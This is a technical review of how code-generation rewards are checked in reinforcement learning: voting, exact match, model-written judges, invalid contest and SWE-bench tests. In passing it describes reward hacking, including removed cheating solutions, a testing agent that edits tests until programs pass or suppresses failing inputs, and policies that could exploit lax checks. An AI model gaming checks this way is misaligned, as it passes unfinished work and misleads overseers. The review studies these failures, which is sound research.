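Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three versions, mostly by outvoting the rare bad version. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. But 419 is about as many failures as a typical faulty version had alone, because a group in which two members have the same bug fails whenever that bug appears.

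*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect more broadly, with 12 models and 224 contest-style problems. The study compared how much a majority vote actually improved reliability with how much it would have if the programs failed independently. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the gain expected under independence, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The same-model figure is the relevant one for reinforcement learning, because every candidate in a group comes from the same policy.

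### Agreement as a reward

Xu, Chen and colleagues tried using agreement between programs to train a model on problems with no known answers. For each problem, the model writes about ten test inputs and then 16 programs. Each program's reward is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output. If outputs tie for most common, each of them counts.

They used two sizes of the Qwen3 model to check this score against hidden tests. Programs that agreed with the majority on at most half the inputs were wrong more than 91% of the time. Programs that agreed on every input were still wrong 44% of the time with the smaller model and 52% with the larger one. Low agreement is therefore good evidence that a program is wrong, but even full agreement doesn't reliably show that it is right.

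The coin problem shows how scoring programs by agreement with the majority can mislead training. Suppose that five of eight programs always take the largest coin, the other three are correct, and the two groups give different outputs on four of the ten inputs. The five faulty programs are the majority, so each scores 1, while the correct ones score 0.6. With GRPO, the faulty programs get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. The update makes the bug more common, so the faulty majority is larger next time.

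Voting is even less reliable when a problem has many valid answers. The four correct scheduling programs from earlier print four different orders, so each order gets one vote. If two faulty programs both print 2 1 4 3, that order wins with two votes.

The training results fit this picture. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench contest problems that each model solved with one attempt and with at least one of 16 attempts:

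| Reward | Smaller model, 1 attempt | Smaller, 16 attempts | Larger model, 1 attempt | Larger, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| Agreement | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Public tests with known answers | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| Agreement, used mainly as a penalty | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

Rewarding agreement directly made the models slightly better at a single attempt but clearly worse over 16 attempts, because their programs became more alike. In the last row, Xu, Chen and colleagues ignored the half of each group that agreed most and used only the scores of the other half, which were usually low enough to count as penalties. They also limited how random the model's choices could become. Together, these changes worked much better than rewarding agreement directly, and beat training on real public tests. The run with public tests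 used ordinary GRPO without either change, so the comparison doesn't show that agreement is a better signal than known answers.

Penalising disagreement relies on the minority usually being wrong. In the coin example, it would still penalise the three correct programs. It would also penalise a policy's first correct solution to a problem it normally gets wrong, which is the most important solution to reward in training.

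## How many correct solutions does answer matching reject, and how many are recovered?

Exact match, like majority voting, can penalise correct programs. How often it does so depends first on how many problems have more than one right answer.

Zheng and colleagues, who developed the ScaleBox system for running and checking programs, used the language model Qwen3-235B to classify 34,757 Python problems, based on their statements, by whether exact match could judge them. The model marked 14.57%, about 5,060, as needing a special judge. Of these, 78.26% allow several outputs and 21.74% need a numerical tolerance.

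The prompt gave the model typical signs to look for, such as the phrase "print any of them". A statement that leaves the choice implicit could slip through, and Zheng and colleagues don't report checking the labels by hand. A much smaller count in *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of problems from Codeforces, came out twice as high:

| Source of the count | Problems examined | Need a special judge |
|---|---|---|
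| Zheng and colleagues, whole collection | 34,757 | 14.57% |
| Zheng and colleagues, training set | 26,000 | About 11% |
| Deng and colleagues, USACO problems | 39 | 15% |
| *CodeElo*, random sample | 100 | 30% |

The last figure comes from a sample of 100, so it could be off by about nine points either way by chance, but it would still be well above 14.57%. The share probably varies with the source of the problems.

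Many training sets and benchmarks have no custom checkers for such problems. Wang and colleagues, who built CodeContests+, list seven widely used collections, none of which has them. Some researchers leave these problems out. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), for example, excludes every problem that needs a special judge.

### How many reference solutions fail?

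Exact match still accepts correct programs that break ties the same way as the stored answer. Zheng and colleagues tested it on the reference solutions that come with the problems, which are already known to be correct, and report a failure rate of 59.01%. A reference solution can fail its own problem's tests if a different program produced the stored outputs.

They write in their introduction that exact match falsely rejects 59.01% of the "correct solutions" to problems that need a special judge, but where they describe the measurement, they write that 59.01% of the "ground-truth solutions" fail. The second wording is narrower and probably closer to what they measured. With one reference solution per problem, it means that exact match rejects a known correct program on about 8.6% of all the problems (59.01% of 14.57%), or roughly 3,000.

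This figure doesn't measure the share of a policy's correct programs that exact match would reject, because a correct program that breaks ties differently can fail even when the reference solution passes. A reference solution can also fail because a test is broken, and a better comparison wouldn't fix that.

Zheng and colleagues' training set gives a stricter count, because a special judge also had to accept the rejected solution. Of its 26,000 problems, 2,800 needed a special judge. For 1,200 of those (about 43%, or 4.6% of the whole set), exact match rejected the reference solution and the judge accepted it. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since here a different language model picked out the problems and each problem had at least five tests.

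Each extra test is another chance for a correct program to fail exact match. Suppose a correct program chooses the same valid answer as the stored output on half of all test cases, independently each time. It would pass all of ten cases only about once in a thousand times. Contest input files often contain several cases, a format that *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* reports for 439 of its 500 problems.

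### Training with and without special judges

To find out whether these rejections affect training, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, once with exact match and once with special judges that a language model wrote. They did this on the 1,200 affected problems and again on all 26,000. They then tested each model on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, with four attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

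| Training problems | Check | LiveCodeBench v5 (279 problems) | LiveCodeBench v6 (170 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 25.09 | 27.21 |
| 1,200 affected | Exact match | 27.24 | 27.94 |
| 1,200 affected | Special judges | 33.15 | 32.35 |
| 26,000 mixed | Exact match | 37.19 | 34.12 |
| 26,000 mixed | Special judges | 38.17 | 36.03 |

On the affected problems, special judges raised the v5 score by 5.91 percentage points, or 66 more successes in 1,116 attempts. This increase is probably too large to be due to chance in sampling the attempts.

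However, the choice of problems favours the special judges. Exact match rejects a known correct solution on every one of these problems, so it probably rejects most of the policy's correct programs too. When it rejects all eight programs in a group, the policy learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. The exact-match run gained only 2.15 points over the untrained model on v5 and 0.73 on v6, which suggests that the policy had little to learn from. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing training on 1,200 problems with hardly training at all. It shows that a bad check can make a problem useless for training, but it doesn't measure how much such problems matter in an ordinary mixture.

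The full training set is a better guide to that, and the gains there were much smaller. Special judges added 0.98 points on v5 and 1.91 on v6, which is 11 more successes in 1,116 attempts and 13 more in 680. Differences of this size could come from sampling alone. The two results also aren't fully independent, because v5 runs to February 2025 and v6 starts in January 2025.

Zheng and colleagues report no repeat runs. Two training runs that differ only in random seed can end with different scores, so one run per setting can't establish a gain of one or two points. They also trained only one model and acknowledge that their evaluation covers particular model sizes and benchmarks.

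A model trained on the set without its 2,800 multi-answer and tolerance problems would also have been a useful comparison, since dropping these problems is much easier than writing a judge for each. If that model did as well as the one trained with special judges, there would be little reason to write judges for training, except for problems from which a model could learn something it couldn't learn from the others.

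Training rewards were higher with special judges, but this is weak evidence that the judges were right. ScaleBox runs a special judge only after exact match has rejected an output, so the judge can only turn rejections into acceptances. The average reward would rise even if some of these acceptances were wrong, and judges written by language models do make such mistakes.

### Invalid tests in CodeContests

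A collection can also reject correct programs because its tests are wrong. The original CodeContests, released with AlphaCode, got most of its tests by altering existing inputs. Wang and colleagues checked these tests with 1.72 million contestant submissions, each already labelled correct or incorrect. The submissions covered 10,166 problems, with up to 100 of each kind per problem.

On more than 4,000 problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. The high true negative rate doesn't show that these tests are good, since tests that reject almost every program also reject the incorrect ones. A policy could hardly ever earn a reward on these problems.

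Wang and colleagues blame the rejection of correct programs on invalid test inputs and on the lack of checkers for problems with more than one correct answer. When they ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1% of the inputs obeyed the problem's constraints. The problems had about 100 tests on average, and a single invalid test can be enough to reject a correct program.

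They don't report how many of the 4,000 problems each cause accounts for, but the prevalence figures put a rough limit on the second cause. About 1,480 of the 10,166 problems would need a special judge at the 14.57% rate, and about 3,050 at the 30% found in *CodeElo*. Even if exact match rejected nearly every correct submission to all of those, at least 950 of the 4,000 problems would need another explanation at the higher rate, and more than 2,500 at the lower rate.

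The rebuilt version, CodeContests+, includes validated inputs and a checker for each problem. When it has about as many tests as the original, almost twice as many problems reach both a TPR and a TNR of 90%. With a quarter as many tests, the number of such problems is still more than 80% higher than in the original, so most of the improvement comes from better tests and checkers rather than more tests.

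Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each version and tested it on LiveCodeBench, with 15 attempts at each problem:

| LiveCodeBench problems | Trained on CodeContests | Trained on CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

All three differences favour the new version, but the largest is 2.6 points, and each comes from a comparison of two trained models. The new version had checkers, valid inputs and harder tests, and Wang and colleagues used only problems on which its tests reached 90% on both measures. Because all of this changed at once, the experiment supports repairing a collection as a whole but can't show how much the checkers contributed.

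### A conflicting measurement

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, measured the same collections with about 11 million solutions. They also used each collection to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 25.05% on LiveCodeBench before this reinforcement learning:

| Tests | TPR | TNR | LiveCodeBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.18% | 81.52% | 27.10% |
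| CodeContests+, about 25 per problem | 85.68% | 86.03% | 26.52% |
| CodeContests+, about 62 per problem | 85.05% | 88.82% | 29.17% |
| CodeContests+, about 97 per problem | 83.84% | 89.35% | 29.61% |
| HardTests, which targets difficult cases | 68.06% | 89.17% | 26.54% |
| Cai and colleagues' own version | 89.37% | 90.89% | 34.57% |

A TPR of 85% for the original tests is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' result. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 10%, the average TPR can't exceed about 65%, even if the tests for every other problem accept all correct submissions.

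The difference may come from how Cai and colleagues chose their solutions. They kept a solution labelled correct only if it passed all of the problem's public tests. If those tests compare strings, this step removes many of the correct programs that exact match would later reject. They also wrote checkers, which raised the TPR of every collection and slightly lowered the TNR. If they used those checkers in the comparison, the 85% figure overstates how well exact match performs. Neither study therefore gives a reliable false negative rate for exact match alone.

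The training results only partly support CodeContests+. It scored 2.51 points above the original with the most tests but 0.58 points below it with the fewest. Of these two versions, the one with the most tests had the lower TPR, so its gain can't come from accepting more correct programs. Its higher TNR may explain the gain, although these are again small differences between individual runs.

Cai and colleagues' own tests did best on every measure in the table. However, they revised those tests up to three times after seeing which known solutions the tests misclassified, then evaluated them on the same pool of solutions. This inflates the TPR and TNR but doesn't directly affect the LiveCodeBench score.

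### LiveCodeBench problems that accept one answer

All these training results depend on LiveCodeBench, which has checking errors of its own. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, lists nine of its harder problems with confirmed defects. At least five of them demand one particular answer where the problem allows others:

| Problem | What the problem allows | What the checker accepts |
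|---|---|---|
| abc396_e | Any valid sequence with the smallest sum | One stored sequence |
| arc188_c | Any valid set of "confused" members | One stored set |
| arc185_c | Any valid triple of positions | One stored triple |
| arc190_a | Any sequence with the lowest cost | One stored sequence, which isn't the cheapest |
| arc195_c | Any valid placement, or "No" if none exists | One stored placement, and not every correct "No" |

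In the fourth problem, a program that finds the cheapest sequence simply gets marked wrong, where a contest checker would report Fail.

Other problems on the list have bad data. In abc397_d, one stored answer contains a 0 although the problem asks for positive integers, so a program that correctly prints −1 fails that test. By contrast, the defect in abc385_f had practically no effect on any verdict.

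Gomez had eight models from 2026 attempt each of the nine problems five times, then judged the solutions again with newly written checkers. In the basic setting, 123 of the 360 attempts (34%) passed all the original tests. After Gomez credited correct programs that the original checkers had rejected and removed confirmed cheating, the number of solved attempts rose to 182 (51%). The two counts don't use exactly the same tests, so the difference only approximates the number of correct solutions recovered. Gomez also chose the problems for their defects, so the result doesn't show how common such defects are in LiveCodeBench.

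These errors could hide part of the benefit of training with special judges, because a policy that learns to solve problems with several correct answers will still lose points when the benchmark accepts only one of them.

### Tests from real software projects

In repository work, a correct patch often fails for a different reason, because the tests depend on details that the task doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%:

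| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are the most likely to have bad tests. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks, and o3's success on those shows only that their tests accept at least one solution.

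One flawed task, from the Python code checker Pylint, is to produce diagrams that show the types declared in the code. The developers' tests import a function named get_annotation, which does not appear in the task description, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In a task from the SymPy library, the developers fixed three issues in one patch. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one.

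A special judge can't easily repair tasks like these, because their descriptions omit information that the tests require. Someone has to add the function name and the other two issues to the description, or remove them from the tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, but they still missed some problems.

Some models pass these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter named edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the possibility that version 4.1 of the project had added it. If such tests provided the reward, training would favour remembering the developers' choices over fixing the issue.

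OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts wrote a list of requirements for each task and people checked the tests. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

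These figures aren't rates of false negatives, because they include tasks whose tests are too lax and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. A model may also still be able to pass a broken task. OpenAI gives 80.3% as the highest pass rate frontier models had reached. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark.

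*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure closer to a false-negative rate. Its author audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because the task was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests, for example, required the exact class names the developers used. This is one person's audit, but it found the same kind of fault as OpenAI's reviewers did.

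### Rejections that no checker removes

A checker judges only the output, so it can't accept a program that never finishes. *AutoCode* (2025) lists the contest verdicts for exceeding the time or memory limit and for crashing separately from Wrong Answer. Many of these rejections are deserved, because the problem also requires an efficient method.

A time limit produces false negatives when it rejects correct programs for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. Python can run tens of times slower than C++, so a limit chosen for C++ may reject a Python program that uses the intended algorithm. A busy machine can have the same effect. A program that takes 1.6 seconds on its own might take 2.3 seconds when the training system runs many programs at once, and under a 2-second limit it would then get a reward of 0. ScaleBox, for example, runs tests in parallel and limits elapsed time. Measuring processor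 time, or rerunning programs that narrowly exceed the limit, would reduce errors caused by machine load.

OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could also fail just because of the operating system or Python version.

Detecting invalid inputs requires a validator instead. USACO's own tests didn't need validators, but Deng and colleagues wanted models to propose new inputs, so they had to write a validator for each of their 39 USACO problems. Each proposed input had to pass the validator before any program ran on it.

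An unclear problem statement is harder to repair. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest distance between two points in a list but doesn't specify whether a repeated point counts twice. One programmer prints 0 for a list with a repeat, and another prints the smallest distance between different points. A special judge that enforces one reading rejects a reasonable solution, while one that accepts both may let through a solution based on a misreading. Wang and colleagues removed problems with unclear requirements, missing input ranges or incorrect sample formats. Removing these and other unsuitable problems, such as those that need images or an interactor, cut CodeContests from 13,610 problems to 11,690.

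## How reliable are checks written by language models?

A special judge can recover correct programs that exact match rejects, but somebody has to write one for each problem that needs it. Zheng and colleagues' training set needed 2,800 of them. At an hour each, writing them would take about a year and a half of full-time work, and every problem also needs test inputs. Other collections are larger, such as HardTests, which has 47,136 problems according to *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 problems have a public statement and a known solution, but most contest sites keep their tests private. The people who build training sets therefore have language models write the checks.

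### From a problem statement to a judge

ScaleBox, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, produces its special judges in four steps:

1. A language model reads the problem statement and decides whether the problem has several right answers or needs a numerical tolerance. It also gives a confidence score, which the developers can use to filter out guesses.
2. A model sees one example problem with its judge, then writes a judge in Python for the new problem. The judge reads the same three files as a testlib checker.
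3. The system runs the judge on a solution known to be correct, which the judge must accept, and on an empty or known incorrect output, which it must reject.
4. If the judge fails either test, the model writes another.

The third step catches judges that crash or always give the same verdict, but it can miss a judge that leaves out one condition. For example, the scheduling judge without the test for repeated numbers wrongly accepts 1 2 4 4. It still accepts the known solution and rejects an empty output, so it passes the step unless one of the known incorrect outputs repeats a task.

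To measure accuracy, Zheng and colleagues took 27 problems from AetherCode, a benchmark of difficult contest problems that comes with judges written by people. They had each of four models try up to 20 times per problem and scored the judges that passed the filter. The test used 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions, and the last two columns convert the average rates into approximate numbers of submissions:

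| Model that wrote the judges | TPR | TNR | Correct but rejected | Incorrect but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% | 10 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% | 10 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% | 26 | 41 |

Attempts that failed the filter don't count against a model here, so the table doesn't show how often a model fails to write a usable judge.

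### Fewer false negatives, more false positives

If the stored answers are valid, exact match never accepts an output that a correct judge would reject, so its TNR on these 260 incorrect submissions would be 100%. A generated judge can accept correct answers that differ from the stored ones, but it may also accept incorrect ones.

ScaleBox's judges check only outputs that exact match has rejected. Wrongly rejecting one leaves the program no worse off than under exact match alone, but wrongly accepting one adds a false positive that exact match would have prevented, so the judges' true negative rate (TNR) matters most.

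The trade-off looks favorable in the scheduling example, where a group contained four correct and four faulty programs and exact match rewarded only one program. A judge with DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates would on average reward 3.6 of the correct programs and 0.5 of the faulty ones.

On hard problems, most of the policy's programs are wrong, and the same rates give a much worse result. Here is what would happen to 1,000 programs if the judge's rates stayed the same:

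| Share of programs that are correct | Correct and rewarded | Incorrect and rewarded | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 68 | 13% |
| 20% | 180 | 108 | 38% |
| 10% | 90 | 122 | 57% |
| 1% | 9 | 134 | 94% |

The real figures may be better, because a weak policy writes many programs that crash or print nonsense, and even a poor judge rejects most of those. Only about 11% of the problems in Zheng and colleagues' training set used a generated judge, and the training gains they measured suggest that the trade-off can still be worthwhile.

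The spread of errors across problems also matters. The 27 problems had about ten incorrect submissions each, so the 35 wrong acceptances could come from every judge missing about one faulty program in seven, or from three or four judges accepting nearly everything while the rest make no mistakes. The average TNR is the same in both cases, but in the second case a policy could earn full reward on a few problems without solving them. Reporting the TNR for each problem would distinguish the two.

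### Too strict or too lax?

All four models in that test wrote judges that accepted incorrect programs more often than they rejected correct ones. Wang and colleagues observed the opposite when they built CodeContests+.

Their checker agent, a language model with instructions for this one job, first decides whether a problem has several valid answers. If not, it chooses from eight ready-made checkers, such as one for whole numbers and one for decimals with a tolerance of one millionth. If so, it writes a new checker. The system then gives the checker the sample output from the problem statement as both the program's output and the reference answer. If the checker rejects it, the agent has to fix the checker.

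Wang and colleagues found that most of the agent's mistakes were on problems with several answers, and that these mistakes more often rejected correct answers than accepted wrong ones. They don't attach a number to this. The sample test may be part of the reason. Because the two outputs are identical, a checker that wrongly insists on the stored answer passes. (So does one that accepts everything.)

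Wang and colleagues print an example checker with a different flaw. The problem is to pave garden squares so that the paving covers and connects a given set of important squares while killing as few flowers as possible. The checker compares the contestant's total with the jury's before it checks whether the paving covers the important squares. A program that paves nothing and reports a total of 0 therefore appears to beat the jury, and the checker stops with Fail instead of Wrong Answer. If the training code leaves programs with a Fail out of the update, this program receives no penalty.

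Fu and colleagues prompt a model to write a checker, then prompt it again to review the code and correct logical errors. They tried this on 700 problems that need a special judge, with 100 test cases each, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of them. The first pass produced 334 valid checkers (48%), and the second raised this to 426 (61%), leaving 274 problems without one. The 27.5% improvement they report is the relative gain.

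The 95% threshold is also lenient for a reward that requires a program to pass every test. A checker can wrongly reject a correct program on four of 100 tests and still count as valid, but the program then gets a reward of 0.

According to Fu and colleagues, the second pass mostly made the validity checks stricter and the error tolerances more reasonable, which reduced false positives. So their first drafts were often too lax. The three teams probably saw different errors because they looked at checks at different stages. ScaleBox throws out judges that reject a known solution, which leaves the lax ones. The sample test for CodeContests+ lets overly strict checkers through, and Fu and colleagues were correcting first drafts.

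### Test inputs written by models

Even a perfect judge needs good inputs. A language model can write a program to generate inputs that are too large for it to type out, such as a graph with a million points. Wang and colleagues' generator agent lists a problem's constraints and the mistakes contestants might make, then writes a generator with about 20 commands for producing different kinds of input. A second agent writes a validator. When the validator rejects an input, the generator agent receives the reason and tries again.

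These inputs can be very good. In one case they exposed a faulty submission that had passed all of Codeforces' official tests. The program printed 2 instead of the correct answer, 3.

The validator is the weak point. The system checks that the validator accepts the sample inputs, which catches validators that are too strict, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find a constraint that the validator agent missed.

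The example validator that Wang and colleagues print does not fully enforce two of the problem's rules. The problem describes countries on a map as polygons, which may touch but not overlap. The validator detects an overlap only if a corner of one country lies strictly inside another or two borders cross. Two countries that occupy exactly the same square meet neither condition, so the validator accepts them. It also doesn't check that the input contains at most 35 maps, as the problem requires. Wang and colleagues report that 100% of the inputs in CodeContests+ are valid, but this means only that the inputs passed validators like this one.

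Fu and colleagues filter inputs without a validator. They generate 100 inputs for each problem, 80 ordinary and 20 unusual, and run two solutions known to be correct on each input. They keep an input only if both solutions print the same output. This removes some invalid inputs but can miss others, such as a graph with a forbidden cycle, because two correct solutions can still print the same output for them.

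The method also discards valid inputs when a problem has several correct answers. In the scheduling problem, the solution with a queue and the one with a stack print different orders for a valid graph, so the method discards the graph. The remaining inputs mostly have only one valid order. This avoids false negatives, but a faulty program that fails only when several tasks are available at once may pass.

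### Properties written by models

To write properties for ordinary software, a model has to find the program's rules in the documentation or the code. Maaz and colleagues' agent, which found the NumPy bug, reads a module, proposes properties, runs the tests and reports the failures it classifies as bugs. According to Naziri and colleagues, it produced 984 reports for 933 modules from 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of these reports and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs. They drew the 50 from the top 80% of reports as ranked by a model, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower.

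Naziri and colleagues tested the agent on harder targets, two programs from each of five domains: compilers, databases, system software, deep learning libraries, and engines that run language models. They compared it with Proptest-AI, which only gives a model the documentation and has it write tests, without running them. Both used Claude Opus 5 on the same 300 features, at a cost of about $2.20 per feature:

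| | Maaz and colleagues' agent | Proptest-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 2,352 | 6,853 |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real faults among 30 sampled failures | 9 | 4 |

Most failures were false alarms, in which the property required behavior that the program did not guarantee. The samples were small, so the agent's true rate of real faults could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

The study's bug reports look far more reliable. In a wider search with the same agent, Naziri and colleagues filed 180 reports, and the programs' maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 were duplicates of reports by other people. But a model had first discarded the failures it classified as false alarms, and the researchers had read and reproduced every remaining bug before reporting it. A training reward would normally use the failures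 without that review.

For the agent, 70% of 627 failures is about 440 false alarms, or roughly one and a half per feature. If a reward required a program to pass every test for a feature, many correct programs would fail, unless the false alarms were concentrated in a few features. Code written by a policy has more faults than a mature compiler, so a larger share of its failures would be real. The mistaken properties would still reject correct programs.

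The good properties find faults that simpler checks miss. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs. One test compared a text-replacement function in ArangoDB, a database, with Python's version. Replacing text in an empty string should return an empty string, but ArangoDB returned a null value and a warning. For another test, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the rules in a job scheduler's manual. The test found a job listed for a Monday when it should run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

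Some features of these tests would cause problems if the tests were used as a reward. When the agent decides that a failure is a false alarm, it changes the test until the program passes. That is reasonable for a mature library, but if the agent were testing a program written by the policy, it could change the property to accept a bug. Even with PyTorch, the agent once reported a failure and then stopped its final test from generating the inputs that caused it.

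Several tests also discard any input that the program rejects. A test for the PostgreSQL database skips queries that the server rejects, so it can't detect when the server rejects valid ones. A policy could pass such a test by writing a program that rejects every difficult input.

Model-written properties can also guide a model as it writes code. Naziri and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues that uses them to check and refine generated programs. A mistaken property could lead the model to break a correct program.

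### Relations written by models

Qian and colleagues used language models to add metamorphic relations to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. They inspected 1,068 existing fuzzing programs and found that 63.9% had no check of their own and relied on crashes to reveal bugs.

The researchers then took one fuzzing program from each of ten software libraries. Three language models, each given five styles of prompt, wrote 3,475 relations. Two of the researchers reviewed the relations and kept one only if both agreed that it applied to the library, which left 77.3%. The models then turned the remaining relations into tests, with up to five attempts to make the code compile. Of the 12,351 resulting tests, 50.4% were valid. If those rates are typical, there is about a 39% chance that a proposed relation applies to the library and that a test written from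 it is valid.

Relations that look obvious can still need a precondition. In one of the examples that Qian and colleagues give the models, adding an attribute to an XML element should increase its attribute count by 1. XML allows each attribute name only once per element, so the relation fails if the element already has an attribute with that name.

The valid tests reached 18.7% more of the libraries' code paths on average and triggered 1,528 distinct crashes in three-hour runs. Some of these crashes may come from mistaken relations rather than bugs, because a violated relation stops the program in the same way as a crash.

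To reduce false alarms, Qian and colleagues discarded any test that crashed in more than 0.01% of its runs. They could do this because these libraries are already in use and mostly work. The same filter would be useless on a policy's programs, because a good test should fail often on them. One alternative is to calibrate the relations on a trusted solution before applying them to the policy's programs.

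### Tests written for repairs

When a model repairs a real project, it often writes its own tests to decide whether the repair works. The usual way to judge such a test is to check that it fails on the original code and passes with the developers' patch. This shows that the test detects the bug, but the test may still reject other correct patches or accept incorrect ones.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured both kinds of error. For 619 tasks in ten programming languages, they collected 27,749 patches that pass the official tests and 54,830 that fail them, or about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. Each model read the issue and wrote tests, which Lu and colleagues then ran on every patch. The last column shows how often a model's tests detected the bug and gave the right verdict on every patch for the task:

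| Model | Bug detected | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The leading models' scores in the last column are too close to rank them reliably. Their tests failed to accept a third to a half of the correct patches, counting cases where the tests gave no clear result. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, accepting 76.5% of the correct patches and rejecting 74.1% of the incorrect ones.

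Overly strict tests can look accurate if they are judged only on incorrect patches. On the tasks from DeepSWE, one of the three benchmarks that Lu and colleagues drew on, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.8% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34.3% of the correct ones.

These tasks are harder than average, because Lu and colleagues removed those on which the test writers consistently detected the bug. They also removed tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to the developers' own code. The official tests still determine which patches count as correct, though, and some of their requirements are debatable. In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected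 a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty setting.

Training can improve the tests. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests. For some runs, they chose examples where the test recognised the developers' patch; for others, they chose examples based on the test's verdicts on many patches. With the same amount of data, the second method raised the share of correct patches accepted from 44.0% to 50.3%, and the share of incorrect patches rejected from 59.0% to 64.4%. With twice as much data, the second method reached 51.6% and 72.1%, but the model's tests still judged every patch correctly on only 3.9% of the tasks.

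## Which checker errors do models learn to exploit in training?

If a judge accepts 96% of correct programs and rejects 88% of incorrect ones, whether it is good enough to train on depends largely on which incorrect programs it accepts. Random mistakes mostly slow training, but mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger can stop it from learning the task at all.

### How random errors weaken the learning signal

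Suppose a checker's mistakes are random. It accepts each correct program with probability TPR and each incorrect one with probability FPR, the false positive rate, which is 1 − TNR. The average reward is then TPR for a correct program and FPR for an incorrect one. The difference between them is known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO leaves this difference unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation, σ, rescales it. For large groups, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect programs:

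average advantage if correct − average advantage if incorrect = J / σ

J is therefore the exact scaling factor for variants such as Dr. GRPO that don't divide by σ, but only an approximate one for ordinary GRPO, because the checker's errors also change σ.

The judges that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for Zheng and colleagues have a TPR of 0.963 and a TNR of 0.885, so their FPR is 0.115 and their J is about 0.85. An exact match that accepts 41% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.41. In groups of eight where half the programs are correct on average, the judge produces about 85% of the advantage gap that a perfect checker would, and exact match produces 46%. If only 5% are correct on average, the figures are about 75% and 43%.

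The judge does better even though most of its rewards on hard problems may go to incorrect programs. A correct program is still far more likely to receive a reward than an incorrect one, and the update depends on that difference.

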